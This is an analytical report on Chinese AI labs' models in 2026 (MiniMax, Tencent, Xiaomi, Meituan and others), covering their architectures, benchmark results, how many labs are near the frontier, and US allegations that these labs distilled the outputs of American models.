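M2.5 and M2.7 kept M2's size and architecture, and most of their improvement came from post-training on agent tasks. MiniMax collected code changes from public GitHub projects, had agents build a working environment for each, and rewarded the model based on the tests that came with the change. For a bug fix, the model had to make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. MiniMax also had M2.7 diagnose failed training runs and rewrite parts of the software that lets it act as an agent. In MiniMax's own testing, M2.7 scored 56.2 on SWE-bench Pro.

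### M3 drops ordinary attention again

Seven months after defending ordinary attention, MiniMax called its growing cost an "inherent flaw" when it launched M3. The new design, MiniMax Sparse Attention, keeps the softmax and the record of every earlier token, but each token consults only a small part of that record. It works in two steps:

1. A small indexer gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and ranks each block by its best token.
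2. The layer applies ordinary attention to 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens. The block containing the current token is always among them.

Each block is either selected or skipped, so the usual training signal can't reach the indexer that picks the top blocks. MiniMax instead trains the indexer to predict how the main attention will distribute its weight over the selected tokens.

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, compared this design with ordinary attention in models with 109 billion parameters, each trained on three trillion tokens. Quality was about the same, at 67.2 against 67.0 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with small differences in both directions on other tests. At a million tokens, the attention compute per token fell by a factor of 28. The reduction was smaller than the factor of almost 500 that consulting only 2,048 of the million tokens would give by itself,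 because the indexer still has to score all the earlier tokens. Total attention compute therefore still grows with the square of the length, though it is much lower than with ordinary attention. On H800 chips, reading a long input became 14 times faster and writing the answer almost eight times faster.

This design addresses two of Sun's complaints, because it can reuse most of the existing software for ordinary attention and doesn't squeeze the text into a fixed-size summary. It is less original than lightning attention, because DeepSeek had already published a sparse attention method with an indexer, although DeepSeek's method selects single tokens whereas MiniMax's selects blocks.

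M3 was bigger than M2, and according to Kili Technology, MiniMax trained it on more than 100 trillion tokens of text, images and video. MiniMax reported a score of 59.0 on SWE-bench Pro, at first sight a modest gain of less than three points over M2.7. Modular's *Day Zero* (2026) dates the release of the weights to 12 June, and NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* lists the licence as non-commercial.

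M3 scored much lower on newer tests. MiniMax had reported 66% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at launch, but in December Artificial Analysis measured 2% on version 4.1. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, also from June, had scored under 5% on version 3.0, so M3's low score probably reflects the limits of that generation of models on long tasks rather than a fault in its attention. By September, 范 judged that MiniMax's main attraction was its prices rather than the quality of its models. MiniMax estimated that M3.1 Flash, released in October, cut the cost of use by another 70%.

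### M4 catches up with Kimi

*新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (Mo, 2026) reported the launch of M4 on 3 December. The model has more than six times as many parameters as M3. MiniMax says it spent the equivalent of 20% of the pretraining compute on reinforcement learning, still using CISPO. It also says it trained specialist models in 28 fields and later merged them.

| Artificial Analysis test, December 2026 | M3 | M4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
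|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 19 | 47 | 47 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 2% | 56% | 68% |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | – | 33% | 25% |
| Average cost per index task | – | $1.74 | $3.68 |

The figures come from IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) and use a newer version of the index than the one on which K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October. *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026) ranks M4 twelfth overall, behind eleven closed models. M4's weights are not out yet either. MiniMax wants to finish safety evaluations first and hopes to do so within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

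Much of M4's new architecture is a response to the shortage of fast memory on the chips that MiniMax can get. Sparse attention still stores an entry for every earlier token. M4 makes those entries a quarter of the size, moves most of them to ordinary solid-state drives and predicts one layer ahead which ones it will need. MiniMax says that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip delivers three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has 13% of the computing power. That comparison changes both the model and the chip, and M4 has about a third fewer active parameters. Still, it suggests that a lab can make up for some of its hardware disadvantage by designing its model around the chips it has.

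M4 and K3.1 Pro are almost the same size and have the same overall score, but their attention designs have little in common. MiniMax's design seems to have made M4 more efficient, but not more capable. M4's lower cost per task is imperfect evidence of efficiency, because it depends on list prices, which MiniMax has been cutting to win customers. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* shows that M4 also generates about twice as many tokens as the median model, and this offsets part of the saving.

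MiniMax expects its next gains to come from training. It plans to raise its reinforcement learning compute to 50% of its pretraining compute, and its head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, says that M4.1 is in development. Lee promised that M4.1 will narrow the gap with Claude Opus 5.5, but not that it will beat it.

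## Tencent, Xiaomi, Meituan and other developers, and those that dropped out

In summer 2025, Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* sorted 19 labs into tiers by their contributions to open AI. Tencent and StepFun were in the third tier, Xiaomi and Baidu in the fourth, and Meituan did not appear. If the ability to build strong models is spreading beyond a few specialists, firms like these should be gaining it.

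| Model | Developer | Released | Total / active parameters | Training tokens, where published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | Meituan | September 2025 | 560B / 27B on average | – |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | By January 2026 | 309B / 15B | 27 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | April 2026 | 1.02T / 42B | – |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | June 2026 | 1.6T / 48B | Over 35 trillion |
| Hy3 | Tencent | July 2026 | 295B / 21B | – |
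| Hy4 Preview | Tencent | August 2026 | 770B / 49B | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | September 2026 | 1.02T / 42B | – |
| Hy4 | Tencent | November 2026 | 770B / 49B | – |

### Tencent

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had released three series of language models by mid-2025. Interconnects was unimpressed by them because their licences were strict and other labs' models performed as well. A preview of Hy3 scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index in spring 2026, according to Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)*, and Tencent released the finished model on 6 July. Less than eight weeks later, Tencent (2026) released Hy4 Preview, which is 2.6 times as large. It has 770 billion parameters, and no base model from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax is the same size, which is some evidence that Tencent pretrained it itself.

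Tencent's Hy4 Preview was about as good as Kimi K3. It averaged 2.99 points in Tencent's own blind test, against 2.94 for K3 and 2.92 for GLM-5.3, according to the *Hy4 Preview* model card. In Agent Arena, which ranks models on users' real tasks, it had a 1.1% advantage over the average model, and K3 had 0.9%.

The finished Hy4 came out on 4 November. Tencent had expanded both pretraining and post-training and added image understanding, according to 李's *Hy4发布，我们让它写了份腾讯研报* (2026). Hy4 started in 14th place on Agent Arena with an advantage of 4.7%, just behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two days later its advantage was 5.4%, and it ranked first among Chinese models and 13th overall, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026). K3.1 Pro's advantage was 5.1% in October, and a score that moves by 0.7 points in two days can't show which of the two models is better. Hy4 costs much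 less to use, at $0.57 for a typical task against $1.47 for K3.1 Pro.

The leading Chinese models also tied on SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language benchmark. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) gives scores of 61.61 for Qwen4-Max, 61.46 for K3.1 Pro and 61.01 for Tencent's Hy4, and SuperCLUE counts any gap of less than a point as a tie. Hy4 scored 18 points higher than its preview, partly because it finished on time. On the coding part, Hy4 scored 57.69% and the preview 42.31%, but the preview ran out of time on 26.92% of the problems. Those percentages fit a test of 26 problems, where Hy4 solved 15 and the preview solved 11 and timed out on seven. The timeouts alone could therefore explain the gain in coding.

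Tencent's team told users in an online question session that it had not published scores on two common benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, because they no longer separate strong models, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*. That is a fair reason, but the missing scores leave fewer figures to compare. The team also admitted that Hy4 overthinks and said its successor would be much larger. Outsiders can run their own tests because Tencent published Hy4's weights on 20 November under the Apache 2.0 licence, as TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports.

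### Xiaomi

Xiaomi makes phones and electric cars. Its first MiMo models, in 2025, were small, and Interconnects could not tell whether the company was serious about competing at the frontier. By January 2026, Xiaomi had pretrained MiMo-V2-Flash on 27 trillion tokens, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three-quarters as many as DeepSeek's V3.

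Unlike V3, MiMo-V2-Flash alternates five layers that attend to only the latest 128 tokens with one layer of ordinary attention. Xiaomi pretrained the model with this restriction. According to Sun, that should work better than adding the restriction to a finished model, as MiniMax tried with M2. The larger MiMo-V2.6 alternates the two kinds of layer in the same way, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the model, unlike V3, has no shared experts.

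For post-training, Xiaomi trained specialist models in separate fields by reinforcement learning. The main model then wrote its own answers, and the specialists graded them token by token. Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models in a similar way, but Xiaomi used several teacher models instead of one.

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 21 September 2026 and attributed most of the improvement to more reinforcement learning. According to Franzen's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026), each training step used 1,568 problems and the model made 16 attempts at each, so 30 steps produced about 750,000 attempts. An attempt was usually a whole agent task running to more than 100,000 tokens. The run took less than six days and cost about $2.62 million, or $3.50 per attempt. MiniMax had spent a fifth as much on M1's reinforcement learning in 2025. Producing the attempts and updating the weights each accounted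 for about 44% of the cost, and grading accounted for the rest. 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that Luo Fuli led the project with a team of only a few dozen people.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was briefly the best open-weight model. It scored 46 on version 4.3 of the index (Artificial Analysis, *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*), which 新智元 notes was higher than Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Claude Fable 5.1 had 53. A month later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55.

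MiMo-V2.6-Pro also lost its lead over other downloadable models after a change of tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, GLM-5.3 and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest among models with published weights, with 32 points each. DeepSeek had improved its model since September, but GLM-5.3 was from August. Assuming that Artificial Analysis retested MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the older GLM-5.3, which had been behind it, was now level or ahead. Xiaomi may have trained towards the public tests in the old version, which would help less on the new one because 60% of it uses private test sets or held-out answers. The new version's different mix of tasks could also explain the change.

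Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of distilling Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026).

#### Usage on OpenRouter

Xiaomi's models have been even more prominent in usage than in tests. Gul reports that Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter within a year of the first MiMo release, and that Meituan's LongCat 2.0 was in the top three by the end of June.

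These figures reflect price as much as ability. MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs $0.13 per task to run on the Artificial Analysis index, while Grok 4.7, which had the same score, costs $3.74. A developer who needs a decent model for millions of routine requests will choose MiMo.

### Meituan and the chips behind LongCat 2.0

Meituan, a food-delivery company, had entered the field by September 2025, at least nine months before the date Gul gives, June 2026, when it launched LongCat 2.0. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from that September, describes a Meituan model with 560 billion parameters. Its router can send easy tokens to experts that do no computation, so the model uses as few as 18.6 billion parameters for an easy token and up to 31.3 billion for a hard one. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) documented another model in January 2026. Meituan's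 success with LongCat 2.0 was therefore less sudden than Gul suggests, which makes it more believable.

LongCat 2.0 is almost three times as large as LongCat-Flash and uses a modified version of DeepSeek's sparse attention. Meituan's indexer first ranks blocks of text, then picks tokens within the highest-ranked blocks. Pairs of neighbouring layers share the same selected tokens.

LongCat-2.0 is best known for its hardware. According to Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, training and large-scale deployment ran entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", which are large clusters of chips designed specifically for AI. The card doesn't name the chips' maker or country of origin. The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* reports the company's claim that this is the first model of its size trained from start to finish on Chinese chips. The size qualifier matters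 because Z.ai had reportedly trained the smaller GLM-5 on Huawei chips months earlier.

The number and model of the chips are less certain. TechRadar attributes a figure of more than 50,000 chips to Meituan, but xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, traces both that figure and the common belief that the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910C to Chinese media and online discussion. People inferred the model from clues such as the chip's memory size, and neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it.

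Meituan's model card allows a rough estimate of how much computation each chip did. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 48 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens takes about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek's V3 needed. Meituan says pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least two million, each chip averaged at most about 58 trillion operations per second, perhaps a sixth of the roughly 340 trillion DeepSeek got from each H800. The estimate is crude, partly because the rule of thumb leaves out the extra attention computation for very long texts, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Two million accelerator-days would take 40 days on 50,000 chips, so the reported numbers are consistent with each other.

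If Meituan's account is true, a Chinese company can pretrain a very large model without Nvidia chips, provided it can get several times as many chips from elsewhere. Meituan also says it never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model during training. Outsiders can't check any of this from the weights, which don't show what chips produced them.

LongCat 2.0 was a good model but not a leading one. By Meituan's figures, it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, against 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8, and was five to eight points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. MiniMax had reported a SWE-bench Pro score of 59.0 for M3, also from June. *GLM-5.2 is the leading open weights model on the Intelligence Index v4.1*, a post shared by alecco, lists Artificial Analysis index scores of 44 for M3 and 51 for GLM-5.2, the leading Chinese model. If LongCat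 2.0 was about as good as M3, it was clearly behind GLM-5.2.

### StepFun, ByteDance, Baidu and Ant

StepFun first sold closed models and switched to open releases after DeepSeek's R1, according to Interconnects. Its flagship in mid-2025, Step3, handled images as well as text. Gul still lists StepFun among the companies with their own models in November 2026. But StepFun is not among the Chinese firms that Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, named as having open models that outscored the best European one in October. Those were Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

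ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had released a range of open research models by mid-2025, but no open flagship language model. Baidu had published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, though Interconnects doubted whether it would do the same for later versions. Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, had released a model series called Ling Lite. A count of strong labs based on rankings of open models may unfairly leave out ByteDance or Baidu, because those rankings can miss a strong closed model.

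Critics accused Huawei of building its Pangu models from Qwen's weights without acknowledgement. If they were right, those models should not count as evidence that many labs are near the frontier.

### Labs that stopped or faded

Chinese media and investors once referred to the six start-ups they considered most promising as the "AI tigers": Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. By summer 2025, Baichuan and 01.AI were no longer among the 19 labs in Interconnects' ranking. The ranking covered open releases, so their absence shows that they no longer mattered to open-weight AI, though they may still have been pretraining models. Gul still counts Baichuan among the companies with their own models.

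Skywork is a clearer case of a lab that gave up pretraining. The Singapore-based company, which started out in online karaoke, at first pretrained its own models, but by mid-2025 it was adapting other developers' models instead. Its reasoning model OR1 starts from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. InternVL, a series of image-reading models with ties to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also moved from the lab's own language models to Qwen. Good free weights had made pretraining less necessary for both developers.

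Of the original six tigers, only Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax clearly reached the frontier. The success rate among all the start-ups that tried was probably lower still, because investors had picked the six for their promise. Looking only at the three still prominent in late 2026 would therefore overstate a well-funded Chinese start-up's chances of reaching the frontier.

Monthly rankings also exaggerate how many labs are near the top at once. Moonshot, Xiaomi and Tencent each held first place among Chinese or open-weight models on some ranking in the second half of 2026, but more labs have led at some point than are near the top on any one day.

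The theft argument depends on several rivals being able to build strong models now, and past failures don't reduce their number. But those failures are relevant to whether new labs will keep replacing those that fall behind. The newcomers of 2026 were Tencent, Xiaomi and Meituan, all large companies that can fund training from other businesses, so whether replacements keep appearing may depend on how long such companies stay interested.

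### Counting the developers near the frontier

Seven developers reached the level of GLM-5.2 in outside tests during 2026. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, so each of the seven had matched a frontier model less than a year old.

| Developer | Model | Evidence that it at least equals GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June | CAISI's tests |
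| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, July | 57.1 against 51 on index version 4.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, August | 58 against 53 on the index in August |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro update, August | 53 against 53 on the index in August |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September | Ahead of Kimi K3 on index version 4.3 |
| Tencent | Hy4, November | Level with Kimi K3.1 Pro on SuperCLUE and Agent Arena |
| MiniMax | M4, December | Level with Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index in December |

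The evidence for Xiaomi is the weakest, given what happened when the tests changed. Meituan just misses the list because it reported LongCat 2.0's scores itself, and they suggest a model closer to M3.

The field looks even tighter in users' votes. In the chat ranking for 16–22 November, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Kimi K3 had 1,488 points, Qwen3.8-Max 1,484 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,482, with GLM-5.3 one place lower. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, 39 points ahead of Kimi K3. A lead of that size means users prefer the higher-ranked model about 56% of the time, so the ranking is weak evidence of who is near the frontier at hard tasks.

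Moving the threshold changes the count a great deal:

| Threshold | Developers | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to MiniMax's M3, accepting developers' own scores | 8 | The seven above and Meituan |
| Equal to GLM-5.2 in outside tests | 7 | As above |
| The same, with the weights published by 5 December | 6 | All but MiniMax |
| Equal to Kimi K3.1 Pro on at least one broad outside test | 4 | Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax |
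| Open-weight model within 15 points of the leader on the October index | 1 | Moonshot |
| Open-weight model within 10 points of the leader on the October index | 0 | – |

The last two rows use version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. The gap between them was just three points on the previous version. Only eight developers meet even the loosest of these thresholds, far fewer than the dozens Gul describes. But seven reached GLM-5.2's level within the year, so if any one of them had failed, six others would still have done so.

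## Allegations that Chinese labs trained on the outputs of American models

Seven developers have reached GLM-5.2's level, and American companies or US agencies have accused six of them of training on the outputs of American models. Tencent seems to be the exception. The accusers say the six distilled the models through a paid interface, and nobody alleges that they copied weights.

Developers routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives Google's fast, cheap Gemini Flash models as an example. Distillation isn't illegal, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, notes, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. The industry calls unauthorised distillation "adversarial distillation", as in the Frontier Model Forum's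 *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

### What a customer can learn from a model

Worked answers, like those that DeepSeek's small models learned from R1, are the simplest outputs to collect, but they carry less information than the probabilities that Alibaba used for its small Qwen3 models. Suppose the teacher model gives "56" a probability of 90% and "54" a probability of 10%. A student model trained on the probabilities gets both figures from one example, while one trained only on written answers gets a single answer per example and needs many examples to learn the same thing. With enough examples it should learn nearly the same probabilities, so hiding them makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

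Records of tool use are probably more useful for training than single answers. An agent fixing a bug reads files, runs a test, gets an error and tries something else. The web has plenty of finished code but far fewer records of the steps that led to it, and a strong agent can produce such records on demand.

The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. For example, if the student writes four versions of a market analysis, the teacher might mark them 4, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Those marks can replace the fixed rule in the group-average method behind R1. Grading by a teacher is most useful for tasks with no checkable answer, and the student never has to copy the teacher's text. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters describe distillation as a whole as this kind of grading. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader,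 and adds that labs also use such access to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask a model and how often. Coding, tool use and habits of reasoning are plausible targets because they show in the output. The broad knowledge that a model picks up from trillions of tokens is a much less plausible target, because the developer would have to ask about nearly everything. Skills that the model's seller blocks with safeguards are also hard to get.

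Someone who stole the weights would have all of these abilities at once, including those nobody had thought to ask about, and could run the model without training anything. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says developers cannot steal a whole model through distillation, though it can let them speed up or skip parts of the work. They still need a good base model, chips, and engineers who can run the training.

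### The allegations

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. The same month, Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic's post of 23 February was the first to give volumes for each lab.

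| Developer | Accuser | Alleged volume | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding agents, tool use |
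| Alibaba | Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 28.8 million exchanges | Software engineering, agents |
| StepFun | US agencies, September 2026 | – | Reasoning, coding |
| Z.ai | US agencies, September 2026 | Billions of tokens | – |
| Moonshot AI | OpenAI, September 2026 | 16,000 extraction requests | Hidden reasoning |

Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it caught MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These claims are quite specific, but Anthropic published only its conclusions, not the records. It also competes with these labs and uses the allegations to argue for export controls it already supported.

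Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. Euronext reports that the alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. That works out to about 640,000 exchanges with Claude a day. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* attributes the campaign to operators linked to the Qwen lab.

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He also claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models (Quartz, 2026). He gave no details of how the government knew, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that week that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs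 (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) puts the number of requests at 16,000. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI linked only parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot and offered no hard evidence for the link.

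The broadest accusation came on 8 September in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the six as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaigns from late 2024, Moonshot's from mid-2025 and Alibaba's from late 2025, and say that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than that it ordered them. The advisory does not name Xiaomi, which Anthropic has accused separately.

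### The replies

The companies have said very little. The Next Web reports that none of the six answered requests for comment on the advisory, and Euronext says Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter. The closest thing to a reply is in two older technical reports, where DeepSeek called the OpenAI answers in V3's training data unintended and MiniMax acknowledged some use of "external models" for M1.

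Most of the responses have come from the Chinese government. After Kratsios's post, the Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* translates the statement and describes it as a flat rejection, but the ministry did not explicitly deny that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that in September the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

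At least one American lab has also trained a model on a Chinese model's outputs. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had given away K2.5's weights, while Anthropic sells access to Claude on terms that forbid this use without permission.

Chinese officials sounded a little more flexible in private. According to AsiaOne, they told US Commerce Department officials in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

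### Small for pretraining, large for post-training

Anthropic reports the number of exchanges but not their length. If the average response was 2,000 tokens long, which is a guess, MiniMax collected about 26 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 29.2 trillion it used to pretrain M2. Alibaba would have collected about 58 billion, or about 0.16% of the tokens it used to pretrain Qwen3. Responses in agent work can be much longer, but even at 20,000 tokens each, both shares would stay under 2%. These labs therefore did nearly all of their pretraining on other data.

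Post-training uses far less text. Xiaomi's large reinforcement learning run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro produced about 750,000 attempts, usually of more than 100,000 tokens each, or very roughly 75 billion tokens. MiniMax's 26 billion would be about a third of that, and a strong teacher's responses should contain fewer failures than a student's own attempts. A data set of this size could noticeably improve how well a model writes code or uses tools.

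It would also be cheap. Even at Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, as reported by Fortune, 26 billion tokens would cost $1.3 million, half of what Xiaomi spent on its run. According to the advisory, DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. Using Anthropic's count for DeepSeek and the same guess about length, that data would cost about $15,000. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected, and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models much more. But the main saving from distillation is that somebody else has already paid to build the teacher model, and these estimates don't include that saving.

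Anthropic's February figures suggest that distillation does not explain most of these labs' success. MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet its next large model, M3, scored seven points below GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro was close to GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests. The comparison is crude because DeepSeek may also have trained on other models' outputs, but a large volume of Claude's outputs was evidently not enough to put MiniMax ahead.

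### What published experiments show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. AsiaOne describes three of the papers, including two by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In November 2024, researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them and compiled 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of Qwen2.5-72B. In February 2026, researchers from the university and Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents, which then helped to train a smaller model to organise such work.

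The Qwen3 report names only Alibaba's own models as helpers. But in the third paper, published in April 2025, the month Alibaba released Qwen3, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material, then used it to train small Qwen models. The paper doesn't prove that GPT-4o's outputs went into Qwen3, but it shows that people at Alibaba were using American models' outputs and were willing to publish the fact.

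These projects adapted existing models for particular purposes, so they can't show how far outputs alone would carry a developer towards the frontier. Alibaba's test on a small Qwen3 model, in which distillation beat reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute, is more informative about the size of the effect. But that student had access to the teacher's probabilities and was far smaller than its teacher. A lab trying to match a frontier model with a trillion-parameter base model may gain less, because much of what the teacher could show it may already be within its reach.

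The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs from the makers of the models they distill.

### Do K3's weak points give it away?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 scored poorly on exploit development because it was distilled from Claude. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced cyberattack requests, so a data set built from Claude's responses would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit development. A model trained on it would be strong at programming and weak at exploits, as K3 was.

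This reading doesn't explain why K3 was also weak on FrontierMath, since no safeguard stops Claude from doing mathematics. Moonshot may not have asked Claude for much mathematics. Anthropic's list of what Moonshot targeted, mainly agents, coding and vision, matches K3's strengths well. But a lab that wanted to sell a good coding agent would have concentrated on the same skills in its own training and neglected exploits and hard mathematics, so the scores are consistent with K3 having been trained with or without Claude's outputs.

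Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, as scaling01 notes. Moonshot can't have pretrained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on Fable's outputs in that time, so if Kratsios is right, Fable can have contributed only to the last part of post-training. The Ministry of Commerce also points to the short interval between American and Chinese releases. Its argument is evidence against Fable being the main source of K3's ability, but it doesn't apply to older Claude models, which Moonshot had allegedly been querying since 2025.

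### Faster progress since autumn 2025

scaling01 also tried to date the start of large-scale distillation from the pace of progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese labs have improved faster than the American ones since some point between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power. The timing roughly suits the advisory, which puts the start of Moonshot's and Alibaba's campaigns between the middle and the end of that year.

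He has little confidence in this method himself, and he lists other explanations. Followers know which directions have paid off, so catching up is easier than leading. The index consists largely of well-known tests that reinforcement learning can target. Moonshot and Z.ai, the two labs that progressed fastest, may be the ones whose risky choices happened to succeed, and the period may have been a lucky one. Gains also get harder near the top of a scale that stops at 100, which would slow the American labs more. When he corrected for this, Moonshot and Z.ai still had the higher peak speeds.

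Another of his calculations suggests that training towards public tests explains much of the Chinese labs' apparent speed. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one ability score, much as CAISI's scale does. On the ECI, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. If distillation had raised the Chinese labs' general ability unusually fast, the effect should have appeared there too. Z.ai gained slightly faster than OpenAI, but most of the Chinese labs' advantage in speed does not appear on the ECI. Distillation aimed at coding and agent work might still produce this pattern, since that work makes up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index.

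### A supplement or the main cause?

The accusers differ on how much distillation matters. Anthropic says Chinese labs' advances depend on it "in significant part". The advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed.

Toner accepts that there is strong evidence of distillation but thinks it is probably not the main factor, and considers several others at least as important. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters much the same, citing advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

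The two sides disagree about how Chinese labs would have done without access to American outputs. If distillation is the main cause of their progress, they would have fallen much further behind. If it is a supplement, they would have reached the same level somewhat later and at greater expense. Proof that a lab sent millions of requests doesn't settle this, because a lab may pay for outputs that save it only a few weeks.

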